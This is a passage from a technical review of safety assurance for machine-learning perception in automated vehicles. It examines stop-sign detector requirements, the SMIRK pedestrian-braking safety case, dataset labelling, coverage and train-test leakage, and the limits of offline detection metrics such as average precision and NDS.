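- SR1: the component correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres.
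- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the system detects stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is ambiguous. It probably means that more than 99% of frames without a stop sign must have no false detections. At ten frames a second, that would still allow one false detection every ten seconds on average. But a tester could also read it as banning only false detections made with more than 99% confidence. The two readings need different tests, and a detector could pass one and fail the other.

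### Frames and encounters

SR1 has a more serious problem because it is expressed in frames but derived from a limit expressed in signs. The stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues uses a speed of 40 km/h and a rate of ten frames a second. At those values, a car covers 80 metres in 72 frames, so twenty stop signs produce 1,440 frames.

Suppose one detector misses every twentieth frame, which is three or four frames of each approach, but still finds all 20 signs. A second detector finds 19 of the signs in every frame of their approaches and never detects the twentieth. Both detect stop signs in exactly 95% of frames, so both meet the detection rate in SR1. But over 200 signs, a car with the second detector would drive past ten, when the limit in this illustration was one.

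Misses are correlated from frame to frame, because a faded sign stays faded and a branch that covers half of a sign may do so from every distance. The chance of missing the same sign 72 times in a row is therefore higher than it would be if misses were independent, in which case it would be negligible.

A requirement per encounter would avoid this. For instance, it could state that for at least 99.5% of stop signs, the component must report the sign in three of five consecutive frames before the car is 50 metres away. Testers would then count signs, and they would need many different ones, since more frames of the same sign would add little. The BSI example starts with the right quantity, the probability of missing a single sign, but does not show how its requirement for 95% of frames achieves that probability.

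### From metres to average precision

The next step turns the three requirements into two for the model. The first machine learning requirement (MLR1) is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 extends it across these conditions:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
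| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Hawkins chose mAP because it combines missed signs, false detections and box position in one number. This makes models easy to compare, but the AMLAS guidance warns about single measures of this kind. A model can reach an mAP of 0.90 and still find fewer than 95% of signs at the operating point the car uses. MLR1 specifies no IoU threshold, and "mean" is unclear for a single type of sign. If the mean covered 43 classes of sign, a detector that never found a stop sign could still pass by averaging 0.93 on the other 42.

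The position requirement is the hardest to translate, because SR3 is in metres and IoU is not. Suppose the car estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign. A box with sides 10% too long has an IoU of 0.83, above the common threshold of 0.5, but the car would place a sign 80 metres away at about 73 metres, an error six times SR3's limit of 1.2 metres. Meeting the limit at that distance would take an IoU of about 0.97. For sideways errors, the 0.5 threshold can be too strict. If the sign is 75 centimetres wide, a box of the right size that is 30 centimetres off to one side has an IoU of only 0.43 and counts as a miss, although the error is well within the limit.

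Hawkins acknowledges that the team must justify the link, and proposes calculating distances from the video to show that a box with too low an IoU also breaks the limit in metres. This would show that the IoU test is not needlessly strict. For safety, the team has to show the reverse, that every box outside the limit in metres also fails the IoU test. The oversized box is a counterexample at a threshold of 0.5. A car that measures distance with radar or a map might not have this problem, but its team would have to include the radar or map in the argument.

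### German images for a British car

Five data requirements follow. The images must represent what the vehicle's camera will see and show only signs used on UK roads. Each box must enclose the entire sign, including any hidden part. The dataset must contain equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions, of which there are up to 1,728.

The available data were about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Hawkins acknowledges several compromises. The camera was a different model, which the team accepted because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. The team removed signs that do not apply in the UK, merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class, and used only some of the speed-limit signs. Few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images. It used simple mathematical models for fog and generative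 AI for glare and rain, and checked a random sample of the AI-generated images.

Removing German signs from the data does not add the missing British ones or change the surroundings in the remaining images. British drivers keep left, so most signs stand on the other side of the road, against different backgrounds. This may matter little for stop signs, which look much alike in the two countries, but the example includes no test on British roads to confirm this.

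The team chose YOLO, a widely used type of detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass, and started from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. It trained many candidates, kept those that met MLR1 and MLR2 on internal test data, and picked the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections. People outside the development team then built the verification dataset. They added images at the extremes of each range and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

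The chosen model, 3b, kept its mAP at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze scale measures how much the image is altered, and the example does not convert this into how far a driver could see. It also does not show where 0.5 falls on MLR2's scale from "none" to "high" fog, so a reader cannot tell whether the model passed. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but reports no human results for comparison. Another limitation is that DeepCert, the robustness method, was presented as a method for image classifiers, which do not have to place boxes.

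Hawkins describes the example as one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. A poor result in fog could lead the team to collect more data, redesign the model or restrict the system to lighter fog. The example also stops before anyone tests the detector with the tracker and brakes, although PAS 8800 requires validation in the encompassing system.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

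Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) go further than the BSI example in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Their Swedish project published the software, the images and all 34 AMLAS artefacts for SMIRK. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line.

In SMIRK, if the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the novelty detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the image of the object, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data. If the detection also passes a final plausibility check, which would reject a pedestrian in mid-air, for example, the car brakes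 at full power.

The team added the novelty detector because they considered false braking especially hard to control. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but cannot counteract sudden emergency braking for a traffic cone. When the novelty detector rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the driver in charge.

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. The developers trained the model on three of the figures. Engineers from another company in the project ran the verification on 208,884 images of three others, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, along with two unfamiliar shapes. The main results on these images were:

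| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

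The first row understates the detector's performance because the percentages include images with no pedestrian to find. Among images showing a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9%, and the combination in 98.0%. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

The last row contains a mistake that affects the verdict. The written requirement is that at least 99% of five-frame windows have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. Borg and colleagues compare the result with 3% and conclude that SMIRK passes. With the novelty detector on, 2.3% of windows fail, so SMIRK does not meet the requirement. Readers can check this because the requirements and results are both published.

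Counting windows is better than counting single frames because it limits how often misses occur close together, but it still does not count encounters with pedestrians. If SMIRK missed one pedestrian in 200 completely and detected the others in every frame, about 0.5% of the windows would fail, and SMIRK would pass even the stricter limit.

### What the novelty detector cost

Without the novelty detector, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections. Within 80 metres, the detector cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected all the simple shapes. Some of the original 330 were detections of real children, counted as false because their bounding boxes fitted poorly, and braking for them would have been correct. Borg and colleagues noticed that newcomers to the project struggled to accept that a detected person could count as a false detection.

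The novelty detector also increased the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. On the internal test data, which used two other pedestrian figures, misses had risen only from 173 to 193, so the developers had little warning. According to the published counts, all 2,762 extra misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) involved the construction worker. The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, and the detector apparently treated a road worker as something other than a pedestrian, which is a serious weakness on a country road. Borg and colleagues discuss the weaker results for distant children but not this pattern.

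SMIRK's treatment of novel objects could make the problem worse in use. Once it rejects an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later frames show. The simulator generated 616 walks by the construction worker, with about 112 images each. The 2,546 rejected images could make up about 23 complete walks or be spread across all 616. The number of workers the car failed to brake for would depend on that distribution, which can't be determined from the totals.

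The tests of the complete system are more reassuring. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path, four of them with the construction worker, and SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25. Two ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car doing 16 metres a second, which left almost no time to slow down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before impact. Both count as passes because the tests only required SMIRK to brake. SMIRK did not brake falsely in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes, and it also passed repeats of the scenarios with slightly altered speeds and distances.

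### The limits of the published evidence

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator varies little. Scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the model was exposed to hardly any of the posts, animals and shadows that could cause it to make mistakes on a real road. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and so did every simple shape. The novelty detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than ten metres away. The team has not systematically analysed how much of the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, but expects the data and deployment stages to change most.

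The project's industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the case. A manufacturer with real vehicles on the road would have more to lose, which may help explain why the most open example comes from a simulator.

SMIRK and the BSI example show that engineers can write down the argument for a perception function in enough detail for others to find its mistakes, but neither establishes that its pass marks are safe. SMIRK's 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of how many misses the braking system can tolerate. Borg and colleagues regard their system tests as support for the figure, but the model they tested performed well above it. The tests suggest that this model was good enough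 for those scenarios, but provide little evidence about a model that only just reached 93%.

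## Checking the datasets: labels, coverage and leakage

A pass mark such as SMIRK's 93% means little if the test images are flawed. Labellers may have missed pedestrians, the images may leave out conditions the car will meet, or they may closely resemble the training images. Each of these faults distorts the score, often making the detector look better than it is.

### The dataset lifecycle

Under PAS 8800, engineers specify, build and test a dataset much as they would a component. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes six phases. Engineers write requirements for the data, design the collection, collect and label the images, verify that the dataset meets the requirements, validate that it suits its intended use, and maintain it as roads and sensors change.

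Engineers carry out safety analyses during the first three phases. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data. For example, they might consider "no pedestrians at night" and ask what harm could follow. In a fault tree, they start with a hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, and work back to possible causes in the data. They turn the gaps they find into further requirements, each of which must trace back to a safety requirement for the AI system.

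PAS 8800 lists nine safety properties of data. Abbaspour and colleagues checked whether the publications behind three well-known driving datasets document each one. KITTI comes from a mid-sized city and the roads around it, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Dataset from several urban and suburban areas.

| Property | What the evidence should show | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
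|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels are right, ideally with a measured error rate | partial | partial | partial |
| Completeness | The data cover the input space, including dangerous scenarios | partial | partial | partial |
| Correctness | The recordings match the real scene | explicit | explicit | explicit |
| Independence | Training and test data do not leak into each other | partial | none | none |
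| Integrity | Storage and processing have not corrupted the data | explicit | explicit | explicit |
| Representativeness | The mix of conditions resembles the operational design domain | partial | partial | partial |
| Temporality | The makers allow for the data growing out of date | none | partial | partial |
| Traceability | Others can reconstruct how the makers built and used the data | explicit | explicit | explicit |
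| Verifiability | Objective checks exist | explicit | explicit | explicit |

The ratings describe documentation, so "partial" does not mean that the labels are bad. "Explicit" is also easy to earn, because Abbaspour and colleagues gave credit for a single explicit mechanism. The dataset makers documented what researchers need to run a fair competition, such as calibrated sensors and shared scoring code, but much less of what a safety case requires, including label error rates, coverage targets and the separation of training from test data.

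### A worked case that checks the easy things

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate dataset verification with an example from semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. One requirement is that the dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. In one test case, a set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have annotations, and the engineers learn that the other 1,500 never went through the labelling process.

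Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, so a sample at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. A sample recorded as 70.0% also fails if the annotator miscalculated the figure.

These checks are clear and easy to automate, but a poor dataset could pass them. Ten thousand annotated images of one street on one afternoon would meet the first requirement. Another requires at least 2,200 real frames in the test set, which a camera running at ten frames a second records in under four minutes. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but give no calculation. The limit on hidden pedestrians could also exclude the hardest cases, such as people 80% hidden behind parked vans, whom the car will still encounter.

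In the last step, engineers use experience to guess at likely errors, in this case a detector that mistakes shadows for obstacles, and create images to provoke them. The case study then describes a different error, in which harsh light and shadow hide a pedestrian. The first error makes the car brake unnecessarily, while the second may mean that it does not brake at all, and the two need different test images.

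### Finding the labels that people missed

People produce the labels used as ground truth, usually at outside companies and under time pressure, so the labels can be wrong. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues regard objects that labellers missed entirely as the worst errors. Auditing every frame costs too much, so their system, Fixy, ranks the places an auditor should check first.

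Fixy first runs a trained detector on lidar recordings that people have already labelled. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and both the detector and the labellers mark objects with three-dimensional boxes. Fixy links boxes that overlap within a frame or between neighbouring frames to produce a track for each object. It then discards every track that contains a human label and every track with only one or two detections. The remaining tracks contain things that the detector found repeatedly but the labellers never marked.

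Some of these are real objects and some are phantoms. To separate them, Fixy uses existing labels to learn which volumes and speeds are typical of each class. In an example with an unlabelled truck, the detector reports volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres in two frames, which score 0.37 and 0.39 for plausibility, and a speed of 2 metres a second, which scores 0.21. The track's score is the average of the natural logarithms of these three scores, or −1.17. A phantom whose box changes size from frame to frame would score lower, so auditors begin with the highest-scoring tracks.

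Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset, which a leading commercial vendor had labelled. They searched the scenes by hand and found errors in 32, and Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions included at least one real error in each of these. On average, 69% of the top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for an earlier hand-written rule whose results they sorted by the detector's confidence.

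They also exhaustively audited one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data. It contained 24 unlabelled objects, and Fixy ranked 18 of them among its top ten suggestions for each class. In the same organisation's data, Fixy found a motorcycle that both the vendor and an internal audit had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car, but other vehicles blocked it from view for all but a fraction of a second.

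The 75% recall was measured on a single scene that had already failed an audit, so it may not hold elsewhere. Fixy also depends on the detector. If the labeller and the detector both miss a cyclist at dusk, Fixy has no track to rank. The cyclist then stays missing from the ground truth, and the detector's error isn't counted.

A newer test of automatic label checks found a similar dependence. EASA (2024) published slides from a research project on approving machine learning, in which the project team tried Cleanlab, a widely used open-source tool. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that was 97% accurate, Cleanlab reported 120 labelling errors. The team also wanted to check photographs of aircraft damage, but Cleanlab's label check worked only for classification, not detection. The team concluded that such tools need a mature model and cannot replace human examination.

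### How wrong labels distort a miss rate

The direction of the error depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 900 are easy to see and 100 are barely visible. A detector misses 9 of the first group and 50 of the second, so its true miss rate is 5.9%. The labellers mark everyone who is easy to see but only half of the others, so the ground truth contains 950 pedestrians.

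If the detector misses 25 of the 50 barely visible people who have labels, its measured miss rate is 34 in 950, or 3.6%. The 25 unlabelled people it finds count as false detections, although braking for them would be right. The measured miss rate falls as the detector's misses overlap more with the labellers', reaching 9 in 950, just under 1%, if both overlook exactly the same people.

Labelling other objects as signs has the opposite effect. If a dataset contains 1,000 real stop signs and five advertising boards labelled as stop signs, a perfect detector will still appear to miss five signs out of 1,005, or 0.5%. Those five labels would use up the whole allowance of one miss per 200 signs in the earlier illustration.

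Developers normally examine the misses that a test reports, so they will notice the advertising boards and correct the labels. But nobody examines a pedestrian whom both the labellers and the detector overlooked, so that error stays in the labels. After a few rounds of correction, the measured miss rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Inexact boxes also cause problems. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins wants boxes to include any hidden part of a sign, up to half of it. If a branch covers the left half and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible right half, the IoU is 0.5. A slightly smaller box would count as both a miss and a false detection at the common threshold of 0.5. The team trained its labellers to handle hidden signs and checked a random sample of their boxes, but finding signs that were never boxed requires searching whole images.

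Labelling rules also differ between datasets. In *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) reviewed 265 datasets and called for a standard annotation process. They plotted the labelled objects in six well-known datasets and found that the range, density and number of bounding boxes varied. Missing a distant car may therefore lower a detector's score on one dataset but not on another.

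### Labels made by large models

Large general-purpose vision models now do part of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a result in which semi-automatic labelling with SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in images and video, reduced manual work by up to 33–36% and was almost as accurate as labelling by hand. Their own pipeline uses an earlier version of the model, and another that matches images to text, to look for errors in existing labels.

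The saving is especially useful for video, where a labeller would otherwise draw nearly the same outline hundreds of times. But an average accuracy close to that of people is weak evidence about the few objects that matter most, because a model can outline clearly visible cars very well and still miss a pedestrian in fog. A labelling model and a detector that learned from similar images may also share weaknesses and overlook the same people, which is the worst case in the calculation above.

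Labelling software has some advantages over the detector in the car. It can spend minutes on a frame, use sensors that the production car lacks, and look ahead in the recording. A sign that is too blurred to read at 80 metres is easy to read at 20, and the software can carry the label back to the earlier frames. For a verification dataset, it is still safer to have people search the difficult scenes without first seeing the software's boxes, since a reviewer who sees a neatly labelled image has little reason to look for missing objects.

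### Counting combinations

Accurate labels do not help with conditions that the dataset lacks. In the stop-sign example, three of the six features have four possible values each and the other three have three each, which gives the 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are up to 74,304 cells, one for each combination of class and feature values.

The team had about 52,000 images. Even if every image fell into a different cell, about 22,300 cells would be empty. If the classes were equal in size, each would have about 1,200 images to cover 1,728 combinations. Real collections are far more uneven, because cars record most of their images in ordinary weather.

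Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and many of them use combinatorial coverage. They give up on testing every full combination and instead make sure that every pair of values, or every group of three, occurs in at least one test. For the stop-sign example, the numbers are as follows:

| What the images must cover | Number to cover | Covered by one image | Lower limit on images needed |
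|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 183 | 15 | 16 |
| Every group of three values | 847 | 20 | 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1 | 1,728 |

Of the 183 pairs of values, 48 combine two four-valued features, 108 combine a four-valued feature with a three-valued one, and 27 combine two three-valued features. Each image has one value for each of the six features, such as high rain, light fog and no glare, so it covers 15 pairs. About 20 well-chosen combinations can therefore cover every pair. Adding the class of sign as a seventh feature raises the number of pairs to 1,086, which is still manageable for a collection of 52,000 images.

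Pair coverage is a good way to find gaps in a dataset. If no image combines severe damage with a low sun, the team knows what to collect next. But pair coverage can miss problems that arise only when three conditions coincide. For instance, fog, obscuration and ambient light have 36 possible combinations of values, and a set of 20 test conditions can include at most 20 of them.

A covered pair is also weak evidence that the detector works in those conditions. One correct detection in heavy rain and glare does not show that the detector would find 95% of signs there. The count also depends on the list of features. This list omits snow, dirt on the lens, the background and the height of the sign, so a dataset could cover all 1,728 combinations without any snowy images.

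### Complete or representative

EASA's project slides define a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the entire operational design domain, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they are in actual use. The two aims conflict. High fog is rare, so the many images of it that completeness requires would make the dataset less representative.

Suppose that high fog accounts for 1% of driving. Detector A misses 20% of signs in high fog and 1% otherwise, while detector B misses 3% in all conditions. On a dataset with equal numbers of images at each of the four fog levels, A misses 5.75% and looks worse than B. In ordinary traffic, A would miss 1.19% and look better. Both averages are correct, but neither shows the 20% miss rate in high fog, which a safety engineer needs to know. Separate results for each condition would show it, and the engineer could then weight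 them by how often each condition occurs on the road.

Equal numbers of each sign in the training data help the model learn the rare ones, but Hawkins does not want the verification data balanced in the same way. A verification set with added difficult images helps find weaknesses, but without reweighting, its score does not estimate how often the car will miss a sign.

### What EASA's project could measure

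EASA's slides come from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year project that tried to find practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. EASA intended the results to support its rules on AI and its work on the draft standard for airborne machine learning. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and chose about 20 to test.

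In the project's *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties. A method should ideally measure each factor separately, but none that they tested could isolate even some of them. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis, mainly because most of the methods had been designed for other purposes.

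One of the clearer methods, a form of combinatorial coverage, searches a table of image descriptions for combinations of features that the dataset lacks. It works best with a few features that have few values each, and the result depends on how many images of each combination the user considers enough. Photographs have no such table unless someone writes one, so other methods use the pixels or a trained model's responses to them.

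The team tried several of these on photographs of dents and lightning damage on aircraft. They enlarged the dataset with artificially altered copies, then plotted all the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. The points became denser but covered a smaller area, which the team took to mean that the dataset was more complete but less representative. Calling it more complete is debatable, since extra copies of familiar dents do not cover any new part of the operational design domain. The altered copies also hardly changed the pattern of neuron coverage, and the team concluded that the model was not learning from them.

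According to the slides, the dataset had 5,225 photographs of dents but only 37 of lightning damage, three of which were in the test set. The project aimed to detect more than 95% of damage correctly, but with three test images, the only possible scores for lightning damage are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

Galibert and colleagues recommend that engineers use the operational design domain to specify what the dataset must contain before collecting data, then use the trained model's errors to find what the dataset still lacks. This is sensible, but the specification covers only conditions that somebody thought of, and engineers can find the model's errors only on images that have been collected.

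### Testing on streets the model has seen

Even an accurate and complete dataset can give a misleading score if the test images resemble the training images too closely, a problem called data leakage. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) measured its effect on online mapping, in which a model uses a car's sensors to draw the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car. Such a model is useful only if it works on streets for which the car has no map.

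The nuScenes dataset is split by time, so frames from one sequence never appear in both the training and the test set. But the recording cars covered only about five square kilometres and kept returning to the same streets. Lilja and colleagues found that 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six US cities, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%.

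They then split the data again by location, which reduced the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2. They kept the mix of neighbourhoods similar across the sets and, in nuScenes, the mix of weather and times of day. The table gives results for MapTRv2, the best camera-only method in their comparison on nuScenes. The mAP here is based on the distance between predicted and true lines rather than on how much boxes overlap.

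| How the data are divided | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate places in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Separate cities or districts, averaged | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Lilja and colleagues retrained the models for each division, so part of the drop may reflect training on fewer places. But their pictures suggest that memorisation plays a large part. With the original division, an earlier version of the method correctly drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane line hidden behind trucks and barriers, apparently because it had memorised the map during training. It could no longer do this with the new division.

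Leakage can also mislead developers about what improves a model. When Lilja and colleagues trained on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, the score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 points when training and test data came from separate places. A developer who relied on the original division would have concluded that recording more frames per second greatly improves the model.

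These numbers do not transfer directly to object detectors, because pedestrians and cars move, unlike roads, and the original division keeps the same car in the same position from appearing in both sets. Stop signs are closer to the mapping case because they also stay in place. A detector could learn that a certain shopfront has a sign beside it, and then find that sign in the test images even when a van hides most of it.

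### Near-duplicates and better divisions

The most obvious form of leakage comes from splitting video at random, frame by frame. At city speeds, neighbouring frames may be only a metre apart. If a team picks 20% of the frames at random for testing, 96% of the test frames will have an almost identical training image next to them, because both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set only 4% of the time. Hawkins reserves 20% of the images of each class for internal testing but does not specify whether images of the same physical sign must be kept in the same set.

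Software can search for such pairs. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study that applied perceptual hashing to KITTI and another driving dataset, Cirrus. A common form of hashing shrinks each image to a small grey grid and converts the pattern of light and dark into a short string of bits. Images whose strings differ in only a few places probably look alike. Comparing strings is fast enough to check every test image against every training image. In the aircraft photographs, Cleanlab's search for near-duplicates flagged 143 of 3,659 training images of dents and 5 of 522 test images, although none were exact copies. The pairs that matter for leakage are those with one image in the training set and the other in the test set.

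Perceptual hashing would miss most of what Lilja and colleagues found, because the same junction produces very different patterns at noon and at midnight, or when seen from the opposite lane. Finding those pairs requires knowing where each image was taken. But two stretches of empty motorway 100 kilometres apart may look like duplicates when they are not.

Engineers can prevent most leakage by deciding what must stay together before they divide the data:

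- Dividing by route keeps every frame of a drive in one set. It removes neighbouring frames but not streets that the car visited on several drives.
- Dividing by place tests whether the detector works on streets it has not seen. Dividing by city is stricter, since road markings, buildings and driving habits change too.
- Dividing by time, with older recordings for training and newer ones for testing, tests whether the detector copes with new vehicles, roadworks and ageing cameras.

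The right way to split the data depends on the claim in the safety case. If a shuttle serves one fixed route, its perception model may be trained on that route and should be tested on data from later days. A model for a car sold across Europe needs to be tested in different places from those in its training data, preferably in different countries. For a runway detector, all images of an airport should be in either the training set or the test set, and the same applies to all scans of a patient for a tumour detector.

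Stricter divisions leave fewer independent places to test on, so the result depends more on which places the team picks. In the Argoverse 2 tests with separate cities, MapTRv2 scored between 40.5 and 48.8 depending on which cities Lilja and colleagues held back. They therefore recommend averaging over several divisions.

Leakage can also occur after the data is divided. A team that starts from an existing network's weights, as the stop-sign team did, has to know which images that network was trained on. This is harder with large pretrained models, whose training data may include public test sets. Manufacturers also collect images of their fleet's mistakes and add them to the training data. If those images come from the streets in the verification dataset, the training and verification data are no longer separate.

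### Filling gaps with synthetic images

Some gaps in a dataset are hard to fill on real roads. A team can't have a child run in front of a test car, and it might wait months for the right combination of heavy rain and low sun. A simulator can produce such scenes at low cost and label every object automatically. It can also change one condition at a time, for example by showing the same sign in four levels of fog. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

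They also propose using simulators or generative world models, which produce realistic video of possible events, to create the missing scenes with dangerous shadows. The engineers would add these scenes to the test data as objective evidence that the system is safe in extreme conditions. Without a comparison with real images, the generated ones are too weak as evidence for that claim.

In the stop-sign example, the test could become circular if the team used the same generative AI to add rain to both the development data and the test images, because the detector could pass by learning how that tool draws rain. The tool may poorly reproduce the effects of real rain, such as drops on the lens, headlights reflected from the road and blurred distant objects, since it may itself have learned from few pictures of signs in heavy rain. A reviewer who checks a random sample can reject images that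 look wrong, but may not notice regularities that a neural network can exploit.

Altered images can also reintroduce leakage. Hawkins describes verification images that the team made by changing existing ones. If an original came from the development data, its foggy copy tests the detector on a sign and background already used in development. Making more foggy copies of the same sign does not increase the number of signs tested.

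A simulator's exact labels can include a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a wall. Unless engineers filter out such cases, the test will count a miss when the detector fails to report a person no camera could see.

Synthetic images are easier to justify in training than in verification, because tests on real images can still reveal whether poor training images have weakened the model. For verification, the team can compare the detector's miss rates on real and synthetic images in conditions for which it has both. If the detector misses 4% of signs in both real and generated light rain, the team has some evidence that the generated images are realistic. If it misses 4% in real light rain but only 1% in generated light rain, the generated images are too easy. Agreement in light rain does not prove that generated heavy rain is realistic, so the team still needs some real images of heavy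 rain that neither the detector nor the generator has seen.

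## What offline scores say about the behaviour of the whole system

If the labels are accurate and there is no leakage, a test score measures the detector fairly, but it may still be a poor guide to how the car will drive. In an offline test, engineers score the model on recorded data, so its output can't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the model's output moves the car, which changes what the camera sees a moment later. Closed-loop tests take far longer, so developers want to know how much they can learn from offline ones.

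### What average precision leaves out

AP depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes. If a fault halved all five confidences in the earlier worked example, the order would stay the same and the AP would still be 0.69. But the highest confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, so a car that accepts detections above 0.5 would go from finding three of the four signs to finding none.

For the same reason, AP doesn't help in choosing the threshold, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. They also construct very different detectors that all have an AP of 0.5. One finds only half the objects but makes no false detections, while another finds every object but draws a near-duplicate box beside each correct one. In a car, missing half the objects could be fatal, whereas a tracker might harmlessly merge the duplicate boxes.

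False detections don't affect average precision (AP) if their confidence is lower than that of every correct detection. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten objects and ten predictions, one of them false. The AP is 0.81 if the false prediction has the highest confidence and 0.90 if it has the lowest, the same as without it. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a guide to scoring medical images, shows the same effect. A car may still brake for these false detections if its confidence threshold is low enough to let them through.

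A change that helps the car can lower AP. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) tested a correction that moved small objects up the ranking. This put more small objects among the top detections, but also more false detections, and AP fell from 0.500 to 0.476. A team that chose models by AP alone would have rejected the correction, even though a small object in the image may be a pedestrian the car still has time to brake for.

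AP also ignores where an object is, so a child in the lane counts the same as an adult on a distant pavement.

### Scores that take driving into account

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which comes from the dataset of the same name, adds the quality of the correct detections to mAP. It counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, so a small error in the position of a thin object such as a pedestrian does not automatically make it a miss. It then averages five errors over the correct detections: position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The formula is

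NDS = ½ × [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, error))].

For example, a detector might have an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.3 metres in position, 0.2 in size, 0.4 radians in orientation, 0.5 metres a second in velocity and 0.1 in attributes. Subtracting each error from 1 and averaging the results gives 0.70. The NDS is the average of that figure and the mAP, which is 0.65.

NDS hardly depends on which objects the detector misses. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) deleted five vehicles from each scene and found roughly the same NDS whether the vehicles were near or distant. A simple remedy is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so that a pedestrian 10 metres away counts eight times as much as one 80 metres away.

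The direction of a position error matters too. If a detector places a ten-metre lorry one metre too near or too far away, the IoU is 0.82 either way. But when the error is too far away, the car has a metre less to stop in than the detection indicates. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, therefore score how fully the predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car, and penalise boxes that are too far away. They average this score with NDS to get NDS-USC.

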